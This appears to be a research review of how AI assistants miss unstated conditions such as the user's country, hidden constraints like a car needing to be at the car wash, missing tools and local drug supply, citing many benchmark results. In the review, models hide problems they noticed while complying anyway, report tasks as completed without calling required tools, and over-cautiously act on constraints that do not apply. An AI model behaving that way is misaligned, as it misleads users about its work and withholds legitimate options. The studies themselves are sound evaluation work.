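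One failing reply, to a question about whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, listed the Internal Revenue Service, the US Department of Agriculture and the Army Corps of Engineers, though the user had mentioned no country. Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3% to 5% of questions, depending on their type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 10% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. These rates are lower than LocQA's partly because they cover every question in the set, including many about subjects such as nutrition, where the country often makes no difference. The rate must be higher among questions that depend on place.

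With web search turned on, the average failure rate rose from 9.1% to 13.1%. Gemini's rate fell to about 9%, but Claude's doubled to about 21%. This is likely because English searches that don't name a country return many American pages, although Ceron and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the assistant needs to identify the country before it searches.

All these figures are rough. Two people who applied the rule by hand agreed only a little better than chance at first (kappa 0.28), and moderately after discussing their disagreements (0.40). This was the lowest agreement Ceron and colleagues report for any criterion. All the questions were also in English. A developer could run the same check on draft answers before the user sees them, but should expect false alarms and misses.

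### What changes when the model knows the place

In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same location-sensitive questions with different amounts of information about the user. One user wanted to know which of "our banks" paid the best interest. The models fitted their replies to the user's country about 10% of the time when given only the question, 83% when also given an earlier conversation that implied the country, and 99.7% when told the country outright.

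Nobody could have known that the bank customer lived in India, so the 10% isn't a failure rate in the ordinary sense. The models were still at fault because, as Okite and colleagues found, they mostly gave American or Western answers without asking where the user lived or acknowledging the uncertainty. The 83% is more worrying, since those conversations contained evidence of the user's country. One user had talked about volunteering "here" after a discussion of the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography*, and then asked for the best law school in the country. GPT-5.4-mini suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

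The jump to 99.7% shows that models almost always take a stated country into account, but the test checked only whether a reply suited the country, not whether the local advice was correct. Curran and colleagues tested correctness by asking three models to cite and summarise a relevant law for each of 100 legal problems, all of which named the city. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the legislation. The models got something wrong in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some of these errors were small, such as a citation one subsection out, but the rates of major errors were 24%, 37% and 46% respectively.

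The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and current ones probably do better. The 2024 models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and made an error every time. For the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, the error rate was 39%. So an assistant that learns the tenant's flat is in Australia should also find out which state it is in, then look up the law instead of relying on memory.

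### Four remedies and what they cost

The assistant could ask the tenant which country the flat is in, which she can answer in a word. Asking adds a turn to the conversation, and Wang and Suresh warn that frequent requests of this kind may burden newcomers who don't yet know the terms their new country uses. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the answer could change the advice. "Where is the flat?" is a better question than "Where are you?", because people chasing a deposit have usually moved out and may have left the country.

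Stating the scope avoids the extra turn. The reply might begin, "In California, a landlord has 21 days." A tenant in California can read on, and one in London knows at once that the figure doesn't apply to her, though she has to write again to get her answer. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the assumed scope at the beginning, which makes sense because a reader who finds her answer in the first line may not read as far as a caveat at the end.

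Covering several countries works well for short facts, such as phone codes. It works badly for the deposit, because each country needs its own deadline, exceptions and complaints procedure, and the tenant has to read past all the others to find hers. Each added country is also another chance to misstate the law. LocQA suggests that a model left to choose the countries will include the United States and the more populous ones, so a tenant in Honduras may read the whole list without finding her own.

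The user only has to give permission to share device location, but none of these studies tested it. Okite and colleagues' result for a stated country suggests that models would readily use the information. However, the tenant's phone may not be in the same place as the flat she is asking about. A network address can also mislead if she uses a private network that routes her traffic abroad. Precise coordinates reveal more about her than necessary, since the country and state are enough for most deposit rules.

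These weaknesses matter less if the assistant treats the device's location as a guess and states that guess. It could open with "Assuming the flat is in California, where you seem to be", and the tenant could correct it in one line. When a mistake about a rule would have serious consequences, as with a deadline for filing a claim, it is safer to ask first.

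## Finding the conditions a recommendation depends on

The country matters to almost every question about leases or taxes, so an assistant can check it as a matter of routine. Most other conditions belong to one particular recommendation. Whether a shop sells urea is irrelevant until the assistant is about to recommend urea. To find conditions of this kind, the assistant can start from its own draft answer and work backwards:

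1. Draft the recommendation without showing it to the user.
2. List what must be true for it to work.
3. Mark which of those facts the user has confirmed, either outright or by implication.
4. Of the rest, keep only the facts that would change the advice if they turned out to be false.

Drafting the recommendation first keeps the list of conditions manageable. McCarthy's qualification problem implies that a list of everything that could affect a maize crop would never be complete, but buying urea and spreading it on moist soil has only a few obvious requirements. The assistant should keep the draft private so that the farmer doesn't go to buy urea after reading only the first line.

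For the farmer with the yellowing maize, the list might look like this:

| Condition | What she has told the assistant | Advice if the condition is false | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plants lack nitrogen | The leaves are yellow, but not which leaves | Drain the field, or supply sulphur | Yes |
| A shop she can reach sells urea | Nothing | Use another source of nitrogen | Yes |
| She can pay for it | Nothing | Buy less, or find something cheaper | Yes |
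| The soil is moist | Nothing | The same, since the draft already tells her to wait for moist soil | No |
| She can keep the bag dry | Nothing | Much the same, if she spreads it soon after buying it | No |
| Hail doesn't flatten the crop | Nothing | The same, since the assistant has nothing better to offer | No |

Three facts remain, and the assistant can look them up, ask about them or make its advice conditional on them. The third column already contains most of a conditional recommendation. But the assistant needs to check each replacement in the same way, because a shop without urea may have no other nitrogen fertiliser either.

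The second step is the weakest because models often leave out conditions that most people would think of at once. An assistant can't confirm or ask about a condition it hasn't listed.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to the car wash, which was 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of this question, cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

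The assistant can answer this without specialist knowledge or a search, so the question tests little besides the second step of the procedure.

Models make the same mistake on similar questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% in this category, which tied for the hardest, though each category has only five questions. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reason for longer raised their scores across the whole test by only about three percentage points.

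Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that answers correctly does so because of the car. They took seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read, and gave each a score:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive).

A positive score means the model favours walking. With the car wash at 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking for all six wordings of the question. The researchers also tried two similar scenarios, filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre. Across all three scenarios, those six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts.

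The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash across 14 values between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at every distance, so a model whose decision depended on needing the car there would score below zero throughout. For comparison, they varied the distance to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. In all seven models the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The car wash score still made "walk" about 130 times as likely as "drive". The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Needing the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, but the decision still depended mainly on distance.

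The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. Anyone who tested it only on the car-wash question would have concluded that it was reasoning about the car.

To see how widely models miss such conditions, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In 142 of them, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price points to an option that an unstated constraint rules out. The rest are variations and controls. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. They averaged 84.2% on the 142 prompts, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

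| Kind of constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object has to be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| What a service offers | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| What the chosen means can do | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

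On the first kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. The missing urea resembles the third kind, on which models did fairly well. But HOB's prompts are easier in one respect, because common knowledge, such as what a petrol station does, is enough to answer them. Only people nearby know what a particular village shop has in stock.

Accuracy was also lower when the cue was stronger. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it was 84.3% with the weakest cue and 70.0% with the strongest. A user who stresses how close or cheap an option is may therefore make the assistant less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

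### Right answers that come from habitual caution

A high score on such questions can mislead. A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right, and so does a model that recommends driving because the car has to be there to be washed. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first model still recommends driving, while the second recommends walking.

The same habit could look like good judgment in a farm adviser. An adviser that recommended manure to everyone would do well in a test made up entirely of farmers whose local shops have no urea, because it would never send them there to buy it. But it would withhold a useful option from every farmer who lives near a well-stocked dealer.

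Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, to distinguish the two kinds of model. It contains 100 scenarios, each with two versions, one where a hidden constraint applies and one where a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged every version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action for each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Ten models then answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two actions.

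Suppose *p*ₐ is how often a model chooses the action that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Suppose *p*ᵣ is how often it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. *Over-activation* is acting as if a constraint applied when it does not, and *selectivity* is how far the model's choice changes with the constraint:

over-activation = *p*ᵣ

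selectivity = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

GPT-5.4 respected the constraint in 92% of trials when it applied, and chose the same action in 31% of trials when it didn't. Its over-activation is 0.31 and its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always drove would score 100% when the constraint applied, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0.

Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The human judges scored 0.87, but that score is somewhat inflated because their own ratings were used to choose the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it ranked fourth because it acted on 18% of those that didn't. All ten models acted on constraints that didn't apply more often than they missed ones that did, so a test containing only constraints that applied would have overrated all of them.

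The ten models still often missed constraints that required an object to be present. They respected these 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half. Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

Stating the constraint helped the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout respected the constraint 16 percentage points more often when the researchers added a clause stating it (for example, that the couch was far too heavy to carry) than when they added an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Models that rarely missed a constraint gained little. For a model like Llama 4 Scout, then, much of the difficulty is in considering the constraint when the prompt doesn't state it.

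### Prompts that make a model think about conditions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to think about conditions before it answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt made it write out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving 85% of the time. Jo attributes the gain to the task line, which was mainly about the car in the 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones.

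Another of Jo's prompts left out this structure and supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway. The model then recommended driving only 30% of the time. The prompt gave the car's location, but the model still had to connect it with the purpose of the trip. An assistant that retrieves a dealer's stock list could fail in the same way, recommending urea despite having the relevant fact.

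The structured prompt did even better on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 runs. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the model scored much lower when the same instructions were part of the prompt for a real product, InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt ran to more than 60 lines, and the model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 runs each.

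Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one transcript, the model recommended walking, worked through the four headings, and then concluded that the car had to be driven there. But that transcript came from a separate manual test. In the runs that scored 0%, no reply mentioned needing the car at any point, so late reasoning can't be the whole explanation. InterviewMate's prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, an odd role for answering a question about a car wash. Jo tested one question on one family of models, but the drop is large enough that developers should test such instructions in the full prompt they plan to use.

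Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100, where habitual caution doesn't improve a model's score. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. The researchers tried each instruction on four models, making twelve preregistered comparisons. After they corrected for running twelve tests, the only reliable improvement was a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal.

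Instructing GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions, the second step of the procedure above, made it slightly worse. It respected real constraints about as often, but over-activation rose by about five percentage points. On HOB, however, the same instruction raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. It also raised Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score, but lowered its score on prompts with a hidden constraint from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two benchmarks differ in both format and scoring, so Li and colleagues can't tell which difference explains GPT-5.4's conflicting results.

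A fourth prompt had a worse effect. It instructed the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if the resource really were unavailable. Its over-activation rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Prompts have looked much more effective in tests where every question has something wrong with it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) set models 1,145 impossible tasks, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. Each of three warnings about feasibility substantially improved the scores of both models it was tried on. But a model that objected to every request would have scored perfectly, so the gains could come partly from general caution.

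These results are evidence against only telling a model to list conditions, because it may treat every condition it lists as one that fails. The third step is meant to prevent this by making the assistant compare each condition with what the user wrote. Li and colleagues' prompts didn't ask for that comparison, so we don't know whether it would improve selectivity. The fourth step also needs careful wording, because "Would the advice change if the shop had no urea?" is close to the instruction that misled DeepSeek R1.

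### Comparing several answers

An assistant can also search for missing facts by answering the same question several times and seeing where its answers differ. A model's word choice is partly random, so out of ten replies to the farmer, seven might recommend urea, two manure and one drainage. If the assistant compares them, it may find that they rest on different assumptions about the cause of the yellowing or about what she can buy.

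*LHAW* (2026) sorts details missing from long software-agent tasks by running the agents repeatedly. It classifies a detail as critical if agents consistently fail without it, and uses differences between the runs' final states to separate details that matter from benign ones.

Comparing runs doesn't reveal an assumption that a model makes every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in Jo's 20 runs without instructions, so comparing them would not have revealed a problem. *LHAW* avoids this because it has an answer key that shows when a run has failed. A farmer's assistant has no answer key, and if all ten replies recommend urea, their agreement is not evidence that the shop sells it.

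An assistant can get round this by deliberately listing the possibilities. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a model reads a story with some text deleted and first decides whether it can answer a question about it. If it can't, it describes the missing fact, lists up to four possible versions of it, with room for an "other", and gives each a probability. For the farmer, the missing fact could be what the nearest shop stocks. The model might put 70% on urea, 20% on some other nitrogen fertiliser and 10% on no fertiliser.

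The assistant can then write a recommendation for each possibility. If the recommendations differ, the fact matters. This is the test in the fourth step of the procedure. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, and for a village shop they may be little better than guesses, but at this stage they matter less than including the empty shelf among the possibilities. The assistant still has to think of the shop, and a model that misses the car at the car wash may miss the shop too.

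### Treating the request as a problem with one unknown

A more formal method is to work backwards from the answer to the one missing fact needed to reach it. *QuestBench*, by Li, Kim and Wang, includes only problems that can be solved by learning the value of one variable, and tests whether a model can choose the question that would supply it.

Suppose the assistant has established that the maize lacks nitrogen and that the farmer can afford any of the usual fertilisers. It has a rule that the treatment is urea if the shop stocks it and a blend if it doesn't. A backward search starts from the treatment, finds this rule and checks its variables. Only the shop's stock has no value, and no other rule supplies one, so the assistant asks whether the shop stocks urea. The search never reaches the maize variety or the field size, because neither appears in the rule.

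Models did this well on simple problems. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 91% of school maths problems written in words and 98% of those written as equations. Logic puzzles about whether an imaginary person has some trait were much harder. The best score was 50% on these puzzles and 47% on planning problems about stacking blocks. A conventional search program that explored ten steps deep scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the planning problems, so the problems contained the information needed to choose correctly.

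A model could solve a problem when given all the facts and still fail to identify what was missing when given only some of them. When Li, Kim and Wang kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with all the facts, its accuracy at choosing which question to ask hardly changed. An assistant may therefore give excellent advice to a farmer who describes all the relevant conditions, but not know what to ask a farmer who leaves some out.

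The models also seldom indicated that a fact was missing. In a separate test, the researchers mixed complete problems with incomplete ones and told the models to reply "not sure" when they couldn't determine the answer. That was the right reply for 41.8% of the planning problems. GPT-4o gave it for 0.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6%.

These scores are historical, since the experiments ran from June 2024 to March 2025. Huang and colleagues extended the puzzles to several missing facts and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found that the school maths problems had become too easy to be informative, but models still struggled with the logic puzzles. When a puzzle lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. A farmer's assistant with this tendency might ask what caused the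 yellowing, get an answer and recommend urea without asking about the shop.

*QuestBench* supplies the variables and rules, so a model could score perfectly on it and still recommend walking to the car wash, overlooking that the car has to be there. The method is most useful where somebody can write the rules in advance, as an agricultural service could for the common fertilisers in its region.

### Problems that models recognise but do not mention

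Even a model that detects an unmet condition may leave it out of the reply. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six image-reading models on about 650 pictures, each paired with an instruction that didn't fit it. Some instructions referred to an object that wasn't there, such as a frying pan on an empty stove, and others required something impossible in the scene. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases. When the researchers asked it directly, for instance whether the task was possible given the layout and tools in view, it answered correctly in 83%.

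The gap shows that o3 often could have spotted a problem but didn't, though this probably happened less often than the gap suggests. The direct question specified what kind of problem to look for and required only a yes or no. Every picture also had something wrong with it, so a model that tended to report problems would have done well.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning 41% of the time but in its final answer only 18% of the time. The gap for o3 was about 15 percentage points. The four smaller open models showed almost no gap, which suggests that they mostly failed to identify the problem at all. Yan and colleagues think the stronger models leave the problem out of their answers because training has taught them to comply with the user, although they didn't test that explanation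 directly.

When the researchers required the models to ask a clarifying question, 95% of o3's questions and 96% of GPT-4o's were relevant to the hidden problem. When o3 could choose whether to ask, it did so in only 14% of cases. Every picture in the set had a problem, so these figures don't measure how many needless questions the requirement would cause in ordinary use.

Newer models have the same weakness. On Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in only 27%. The researchers had selected tasks that a strong model failed, so failures are probably less common in everyday use. When they took the cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

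*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that when research agents stated an assumption about missing information, their answers were not reliably better and were sometimes worse. This may be because the gaps agents notice tend to be more serious.

A developer can reduce the risk that a reply leaves out an unconfirmed condition by having the model list these conditions in a separate output and having a second model check that the reply deals with them. The second model needs information on whether each condition applies to this user. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint from CORE-100 scenarios but still gave it to a grading model, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response.

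## Getting the missing facts without asking the user

The assistant could ask the farmer about the cause of the yellowing, her dealer's stock and her budget. If the dealer publishes its stock, or a soil map covers her district, the assistant can check those first and ask her fewer questions. This helps only if the information is accurate for her dealer and her field.

| Source | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
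|---|---|---|
| A dealer's stock list | Whether urea is on sale | The last bag may have sold since the dealer updated the list, and many village shops publish none |
| Opening hours | Whether she can buy it today | Small shops often close without notice |
| A price feed | What a bag costs | The price may come from a town market and leave out transport |
| A weather forecast | Whether rain will moisten the soil | It covers a wide area, and the rain may miss her field |
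| A soil map | Which nutrients the soil probably lacks | It can't include the manure she spread last year |
| A formulary, the list of medicines a health system provides | Whether a clinic should have a drug | The clinic may have run out |
| A calendar | Whether the user is free | It contains only what somebody entered |
| Stored memory | What the user said before | Her circumstances may have changed |

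An assistant can guard against old data by checking the date and telling the user what it is ("The dealer listed urea on Monday"). Data that cover too large an area are harder to guard against, because a soil map that is right about a district can still be wrong about a farmer's field, with no sign of the error. This problem is probably worse in rural areas, where weather stations and soil samples are farther apart.

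Memory needs particular care because the assistant may treat an old remark as a current fact. What the farmer said about her dealer's stock may be out of date within weeks, while her remark that she owns two acres should hold for longer. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases, tests whether agents recognise that a stored fact no longer holds. According to the paper, outdated facts can lead to infeasible recommendations, but a mistaken update can make an assistant overrule preferences the user still has. Its proposed design archives outdated memories and restricts which ones the assistant can use.

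### How the AIEP advisers look things up

The five farm advisers in the AIEP project looked up some facts automatically, such as the forecast for the bean farmer in Embu County. Their developers started work in late 2023, when language models were only beginning to call outside services themselves, so they built a separate module to do it. According to Collis and colleagues, the module works out which outside data a question requires and can request them from a weather service, soil maps of Kenya, or market price lists where these exist. The language model receives these data along with the question and relevant passages from a library of farming manuals.

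For the farmer with yellowing maize, such a module might request soil data and a forecast. The soil data could make a nitrogen shortage seem more or less likely, and the forecast would help with timing, but neither would show what her dealer has in stock.

A lookup can also fail before it reaches the source. One adviser's speech software misrecognized a Hindi speaker's pronunciation of "mushroom", the translation came out as "mosquitoes", and the system searched for the wrong subject. Some of the material in its library also left out important crops or gave little practical advice for the region, and staff had to read even freely available documents to remove outdated ones.

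The largest gap concerned the farmers' own circumstances. The project's agronomists struggled to write test questions that were challenging and had one correct answer. The answer usually depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer had already applied, and which inputs she could find and afford, perhaps with a government subsidy. Collis and colleagues say that representing all this would take more detailed data than anyone currently has. A price feed can give the cost of a bag, but not the farmer's savings or whether the dealer gives her credit. Half of the surveyed farmers who hadn't acted on the advice blamed obstacles of this kind.

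An assistant can't learn a farmer's budget from more precise measurements of the field. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that reads soil probes on two farms in Pakistan and sends advice over WhatsApp. Farm managers there had considered ordinary weather apps unreliable for decisions about a single plot. With the probes, the chatbot could tell one manager that his sugarcane field was still moist enough, and he postponed irrigation. On the other farm, the probe showed very acidic soil under the spinach, and the chatbot suggested lime or neem oil, though neem oil is a pest treatment and would do little for acidity. The worker considered the advice correct but couldn't afford the treatment. The pilot had only five participants, so it can't show how often farmers can't afford the recommended treatment.

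### Settings that an agent could have checked

An assistant may also have access to the right source and never open it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this on a simulated iPhone, where agents could inspect settings, calendars and files but could not ask the user anything. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every item on a hidden checklist. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, and the weakest, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%.

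In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two can share a podcast, with one earbud each, but doesn't mention two phone settings that would interfere. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, so the agent needs to turn on mono audio for both to hear everything. The balance slider is also at 0.85, where 0 is fully left and 1 is fully right, so one listener would hear the podcast much more quietly than the other.

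A successful agent listed the audio devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was in use and switched to the new pair. It then read the audio settings, which showed both problems. It turned on mono audio, moved the balance to 0.5 and restarted the podcast, which the change to mono had paused.

Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. This is probably because a model can work out the need for mono from general knowledge about earbuds, but it has to check the phone to find the balance setting. In another scenario, a user asked for captions during a lecture that was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most agents turned on captions for the phone without checking where the lecture was playing.

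The pass rates exaggerate how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. GPT-5.2-pro also met 72.7% of the checklist items in an average scenario, so many of its failures were partial. Developers have since replaced the models tested, the newest of which date from around the start of 2026. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because each simulated phone had only three to five things to inspect, while an assistant connected to the web must choose among far more.

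### Noticing that the necessary tool is missing

Sometimes the assistant can't reach any source that contains the fact. An assistant that can't see any dealer's stock should recognise this and tell the farmer instead of guessing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill, noticing the lack of a tool the task requires.

The researchers began with tasks that agents could complete, and had three models attempt them. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools that the models used when they succeeded, the essential tools are those in all three sets:

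*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃.

Removing *C* should make the task impossible. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without access to a payment service. This method produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 were impossible.

Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. On average across four sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Continuing used two to five times as much text, and therefore computing power, as stopping. The researchers also examined 100 cases they had counted as completed despite the missing tools. In 91, the model had answered without calling any required tool, possibly because it had memorised the answer in training. In the farmer's case, an assistant doing the same would report that urea was in stock without checking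 a stock list.

Dividing the work between two models helped a great deal. When Qwen3.5-122B planned each task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the pair wrongly continued with only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools because the planner has to list what the task requires before the other model starts. But a pair that refused every task would score 0%, so a developer should also check that it still completes the possible ones. The agents had a fixed set of tools, whereas an assistant that can search the web might find another way to get a missing fact.

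### Learning local prescribing from patients' records

Past decisions can also contain evidence about local constraints. If doctors at a clinic rarely prescribe a drug that textbooks favour, the reason may be that the pharmacy rarely has it. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evidence to adapt a model to the treatment of childhood epilepsy in Uganda. The data were records of 699 patients from referral centres with specialist neurologists. For each visit, the model read the clinical notes and proposed three regimens, each with one or more drugs from a list of ten. It was scored as correct if any of the three exactly matched the doctor's prescription.

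Two paediatric neurologists reviewed the model's reasoning for 60 visits by 20 patients, a sample deliberately weighted towards errors. They found that the model recommended drugs hard to get locally and made too little use of those on the national formulary. One neurologist pointed out that valproate is on the formulary and is more commonly available than levetiracetam. Rajesh and colleagues conclude that the model had the medical knowledge but applied Western prescribing habits in the wrong health system.

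Drug access was only one of seven kinds of failure in the review. Others, such as losing track of which drugs a child was still taking and misclassifying seizures, could happen in any country. The neurologists also accepted the model's suggestions in 104 of their 120 judgments, even though the sample contained many cases where the model and the treating doctor differed, so a model can differ from the treating doctor and still propose something a specialist would accept.

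The researchers' method, called MANANA, gives the model written guidance and improves it in a repeated loop:

1. The model reads a patient's notes and the current guidance, and predicts three regimens.
2. A second copy of the model inspects the predictions, compares them with the doctor's prescription and writes down a possible lesson.
3. A third copy consolidates the lessons that recur and revises the guidance. It may add a lesson only if at least two separate visits support it.

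The loop ran for 15 rounds on 150 visits by 50 patients from group A. It produced guidance that clinicians can read, and it didn't change the model's weights. One lesson was to add levetiracetam before replacing carbamazepine if a patient with partly controlled focal epilepsy tolerates the carbamazepine. In the more accurate version of the method, the guidance is a set of instructions for a few specialist agents, each of which extracts one kind of information from the notes.

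The table gives the percentage of visits at which one of the three proposed regimens matched the doctor's. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced all the results.

| Group and visit | Basic prompt | Prompt refined with clinicians | MANANA, specialist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 37.1 | 66.0 | 77.1 |
| A, second | 50.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| A, third | 53.1 | 75.6 | 89.6 |
| B, first | 44.5 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
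| B, second | 50.7 | 70.1 | 83.0 |
| B, third | 51.9 | 71.8 | 84.3 |

MANANA did much better than the basic prompt, including on group B, whose records it had not learned from. But the prompt refined with clinicians achieved 60% to 74% of that gain without learning from any records. A service could therefore get much of the benefit by having a local doctor spend a few hours helping to write the instructions.

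Scores for later visits are also inflated, because doctors left the drugs unchanged at 85% of second and third visits in group A and 77% in group B. When doctors changed the drugs, MANANA matched the new regimen 39.0% of the time in group A and 55.6% in group B, compared with 33.9% and 46.4% for the clinicians' prompt.

### Passing uncertain cases to a specialist

MANANA also estimates how confident it should be in each prediction, so that a clinic can send doubtful cases to a specialist. It keeps five versions of the guidance from different rounds and gives more weight to those that did better on 20 further patients. The model proposes three regimens under each version, and the confidence in regimen *y* is

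*p*(*y*) = Σ *w*ₖ π(*r*ₖ),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of version *k* and *r*ₖ is the rank of *y* among its three proposals. The value of π is 0.85 for a first choice, 0.11 for a second, 0.04 for a third and 0 for a regimen that doesn't appear. Suppose the five versions have equal weight, and valproate is the first choice under four of them and the second choice under the other. The confidence in valproate is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70.

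The regimen with the highest confidence matched the doctor's in 70% of cases in group A and 75% in group B. In the half of cases where the method was most confident, it matched in 90% and 95%. It must therefore have matched in only about 50% and 55% of the rest, so the method was mostly sending the right cases to specialists. However, Rajesh and colleagues chose these cut-offs using the test data. A clinic would have to set its own in advance and keep checking them as its patients changed.

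Matching local prescriptions doesn't prove that the treatment is good, which is a serious objection to all these figures. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that the prescriptions reflect cost and supply as well as clinical judgment. A model that has learned to avoid a drug because the pharmacy lacked it may keep avoiding it after the pharmacy restocks. The researchers also checked visits where the patient's seizures had decreased or stopped, and found 86.0% agreement. But the improvement came before the prescription the model was predicting, so it can't show that the prescription worked. These visits also made up 92% of the later group A visits with a record of seizure frequency, so they differed little from the full set.

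As a simpler remedy, one of the reviewing neurologists suggested that before each visit the clinician enter the drugs that the clinic has and the patient can afford. This would give the assistant current information that old prescriptions can't contain. It would also help the assistant distinguish a drug that doctors avoid because they can't get it from one that they consider a poor choice.

### The privacy cost of inferring facts about a person

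Inference raises a different problem when the missing fact is personal. Suppose the farmer has asked about cheap seed and late loan payments. The assistant could infer that she is short of money and recommend half a bag of urea without explaining why. If the inference is wrong, she gets a worse plan and has no chance to correct it. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that models can generalise too far from limited evidence. It argues that an assistant shouldn't treat an inferred fact as a reliable memory until the user has had a chance to verify it.

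Correct inferences can be intrusive too. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. Removing names and other identifiers is therefore not enough to make such a conversation private. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that earlier research had established that such inferences are useful and threaten privacy, but had not established when users find them acceptable.

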